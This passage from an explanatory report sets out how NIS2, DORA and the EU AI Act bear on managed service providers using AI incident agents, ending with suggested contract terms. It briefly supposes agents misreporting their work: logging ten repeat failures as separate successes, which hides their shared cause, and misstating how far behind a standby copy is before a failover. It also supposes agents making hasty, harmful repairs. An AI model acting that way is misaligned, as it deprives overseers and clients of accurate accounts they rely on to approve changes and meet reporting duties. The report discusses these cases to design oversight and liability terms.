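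NIS2 treats any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data or services as an incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. An agent's wrong failover can therefore count. Providers must report significant incidents to the authorities in three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact
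- a final report within one month of that notification, including the likely root cause and the measures taken

If a provider recognises a significant incident at 2:40 on Saturday morning, the early warning is due by 2:40 on Sunday morning and the notification by 2:40 on Tuesday morning. The provider must also tell affected clients without undue delay, where appropriate. Reporting does not by itself increase the provider's liability, so providers have one less reason to withhold a report.

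A later European Union regulation specifies which incidents at managed service providers are significant. One test is whether a managed service was completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A 31-minute outage can therefore require a report to the authorities even though it is within the 99.9% uptime promise. The exemption for scheduled maintenance does not cover an agent's emergency repairs.

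A partial failure is also significant if it limits availability for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. Limited availability includes responses much slower than usual, such as those the payment service's memory leak causes. If a provider has 40 EU clients of equal size, slow service at one affects 2.5% of users, which is below the threshold. If the same faulty rule slows service at three of them for more than an hour, it affects 7.5% and the provider has to report it.

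A third test is whether the incident could cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Contract penalties and compensation to customers count towards this sum. A client's own losses count only if the provider has to cover them. A low liability cap can therefore keep an incident that is costly for the client below this threshold, though the time and user tests still apply.

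A provider must treat smaller incidents as one significant incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. For a provider with a turnover of €8 million, the threshold is €400,000, so ten failures in six months from the same leak, costing €45,000 each, would exceed it. An agent that restarts the service each time and records ten separate successes would hide the link between the failures.

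When a provider uses agents, it can also be unclear when the reporting period starts. The regulation treats a company as aware once it has made an initial assessment, which must be timely, and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. Suppose an agent identifies a total outage at 2 a.m. and an engineer reads its report at 7. The provider could argue that it became aware at 7, but counting from 2 a.m. is safer because the agent's report would be good evidence that the provider could have known earlier.

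NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve its security measures, oversee them and undergo training, and managers can face liability if the company breaks the rules on those measures. Companies must manage risks from their direct suppliers too, so a client that NIS2 covers has to consider its provider's weaknesses, and the provider has to consider those of the company that supplies its agent.

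These rules may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) set out amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, but the German news site heise reported that they include no adjustments for managed service providers. BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* shows that the amendments were still at their first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026. A separate proposal would create a single platform for reports under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and its financial rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

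### Banks, insurers and DORA

Financial clients have stricter rules. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank or insurer that outsources its IT remains "fully responsible" for meeting its legal duties. It also remains responsible for handling the incidents it reports and for their consequences. DORA leaves the reporting deadlines to separate technical standards.

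If a provider's agent takes a bank's payments offline, the bank cannot satisfy its regulator by blaming the provider. Whether it can claim its losses from the provider depends on the contract. The bank therefore has a strong reason to ask, before signing the contract, what the agent will be allowed to do.

DORA requires much of that inquiry. The bank must assess the provider's suitability and the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, and must keep a register of its IT contracts. It must also decide in advance, based on risk, how often to carry out audits and inspections. If the service is technically complex, the bank must check that the auditors have the skills to assess it. For an incident agent, this would mean an auditor who can follow the agent's queries, permissions and repairs as well as the provider's paperwork.

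One provider subject to NIS2 questioned whether a client's DORA requirements applied to its contract. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, answered that the provider's status under NIS2 makes no difference. The client cannot delegate its DORA duties, and no other contract or policy may limit its audit and access rights for critical functions. A provider therefore cannot refuse such an audit by citing its AI agent supplier's terms.

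DORA also sets out what the contract must contain. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires one written document that allocates each side's rights and obligations and includes the service-level agreement. The version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman also lists termination rights and, for critical functions, precise performance targets. If uptime were the only target, the provider would still have an incentive to act too soon, so a bank could add targets for harmful changes and repeat incidents.

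### Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, so a managed service provider that uses another company's agent is usually a "deployer". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

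Most incident agents appear to fall outside the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act. For critical infrastructure, those rules cover only safety components. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines these as parts that exist to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used only for performance, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety do not qualify, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, however its maker describes it.

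For digital infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load. An agent that rolls back a payment service is much closer to the ticketing and load-prediction systems. One that controls a data centre's cooling is harder to classify, because a mistake could damage equipment.

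The draft also requires that a member state has formally designated the company using the system as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system therefore falls outside the category when a company without that designation uses it. States can designate cloud and data centre companies, but the draft's list for digital infrastructure does not include managed service providers. If a provider runs an agent for a designated cloud company, it is unclear which of the two counts as the user.

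An agent's authority may also affect whether it is classed as high-risk. In the draft's electricity examples, a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre is not high-risk, partly because it does not act on its own and is only one of several precautions. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. The difference between the two is small, and an agent that carried out the shutdown itself would be more likely to be classed as high-risk.

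The Commission published this draft in May, before the July amendment changed the definition it interprets. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines will not be binding, though authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Providers replace the models in their agents every few months, so they will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

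Whatever the level of risk, the Act requires companies that develop or use AI to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate it on their behalf. For an on-call team, it would make sense for training to include practice at spotting a convincing but wrong diagnosis.

### What a contract for an agent should settle

NIS2 and DORA have no rules specifically for AI agents. They require reports, security measures and clear contracts, but leave the two companies to decide which repairs need approval and who pays for a bad repair. The terms below are suggestions for the payment service, based on the incentives and legal duties above.

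| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What may the agent change alone? | It may restart one payment machine at a time or roll back two, and may not change the database |
| Who approves other changes? | The provider's engineer approves a full rollback; the client's duty manager also approves a failover |
| What if nobody answers? | The agent calls a named deputy after five minutes and meanwhile uses only the agreed fallback |
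| What must the log contain? | The evidence, the exact change, the result, the agent's identity and model version, and who approved it |
| Who can read the log? | Both companies, with a copy that the provider cannot alter |
| When must the provider tell the client about harm? | Within one hour, so that the client can meet its own reporting deadlines |
| What if the provider changes the model? | It gives notice, and riskier repairs need approval again until the new model has a record |
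| Who can stop the agent? | Either company, and the client can withdraw the agent's access without the provider's help |

A client's approval can make it unclear who is liable. Suppose the client's duty manager approves a failover to a standby copy and the client loses two hours of orders. The provider could argue that the client accepted the risk. But if the agent reported that the copy was four minutes behind when it was two hours behind, the manager had agreed to risk losing only about four minutes of orders. A fair contract would make the client responsible for business choices it made on accurate information, and the provider responsible for the accuracy of the request and for carrying out exactly what the client approved.
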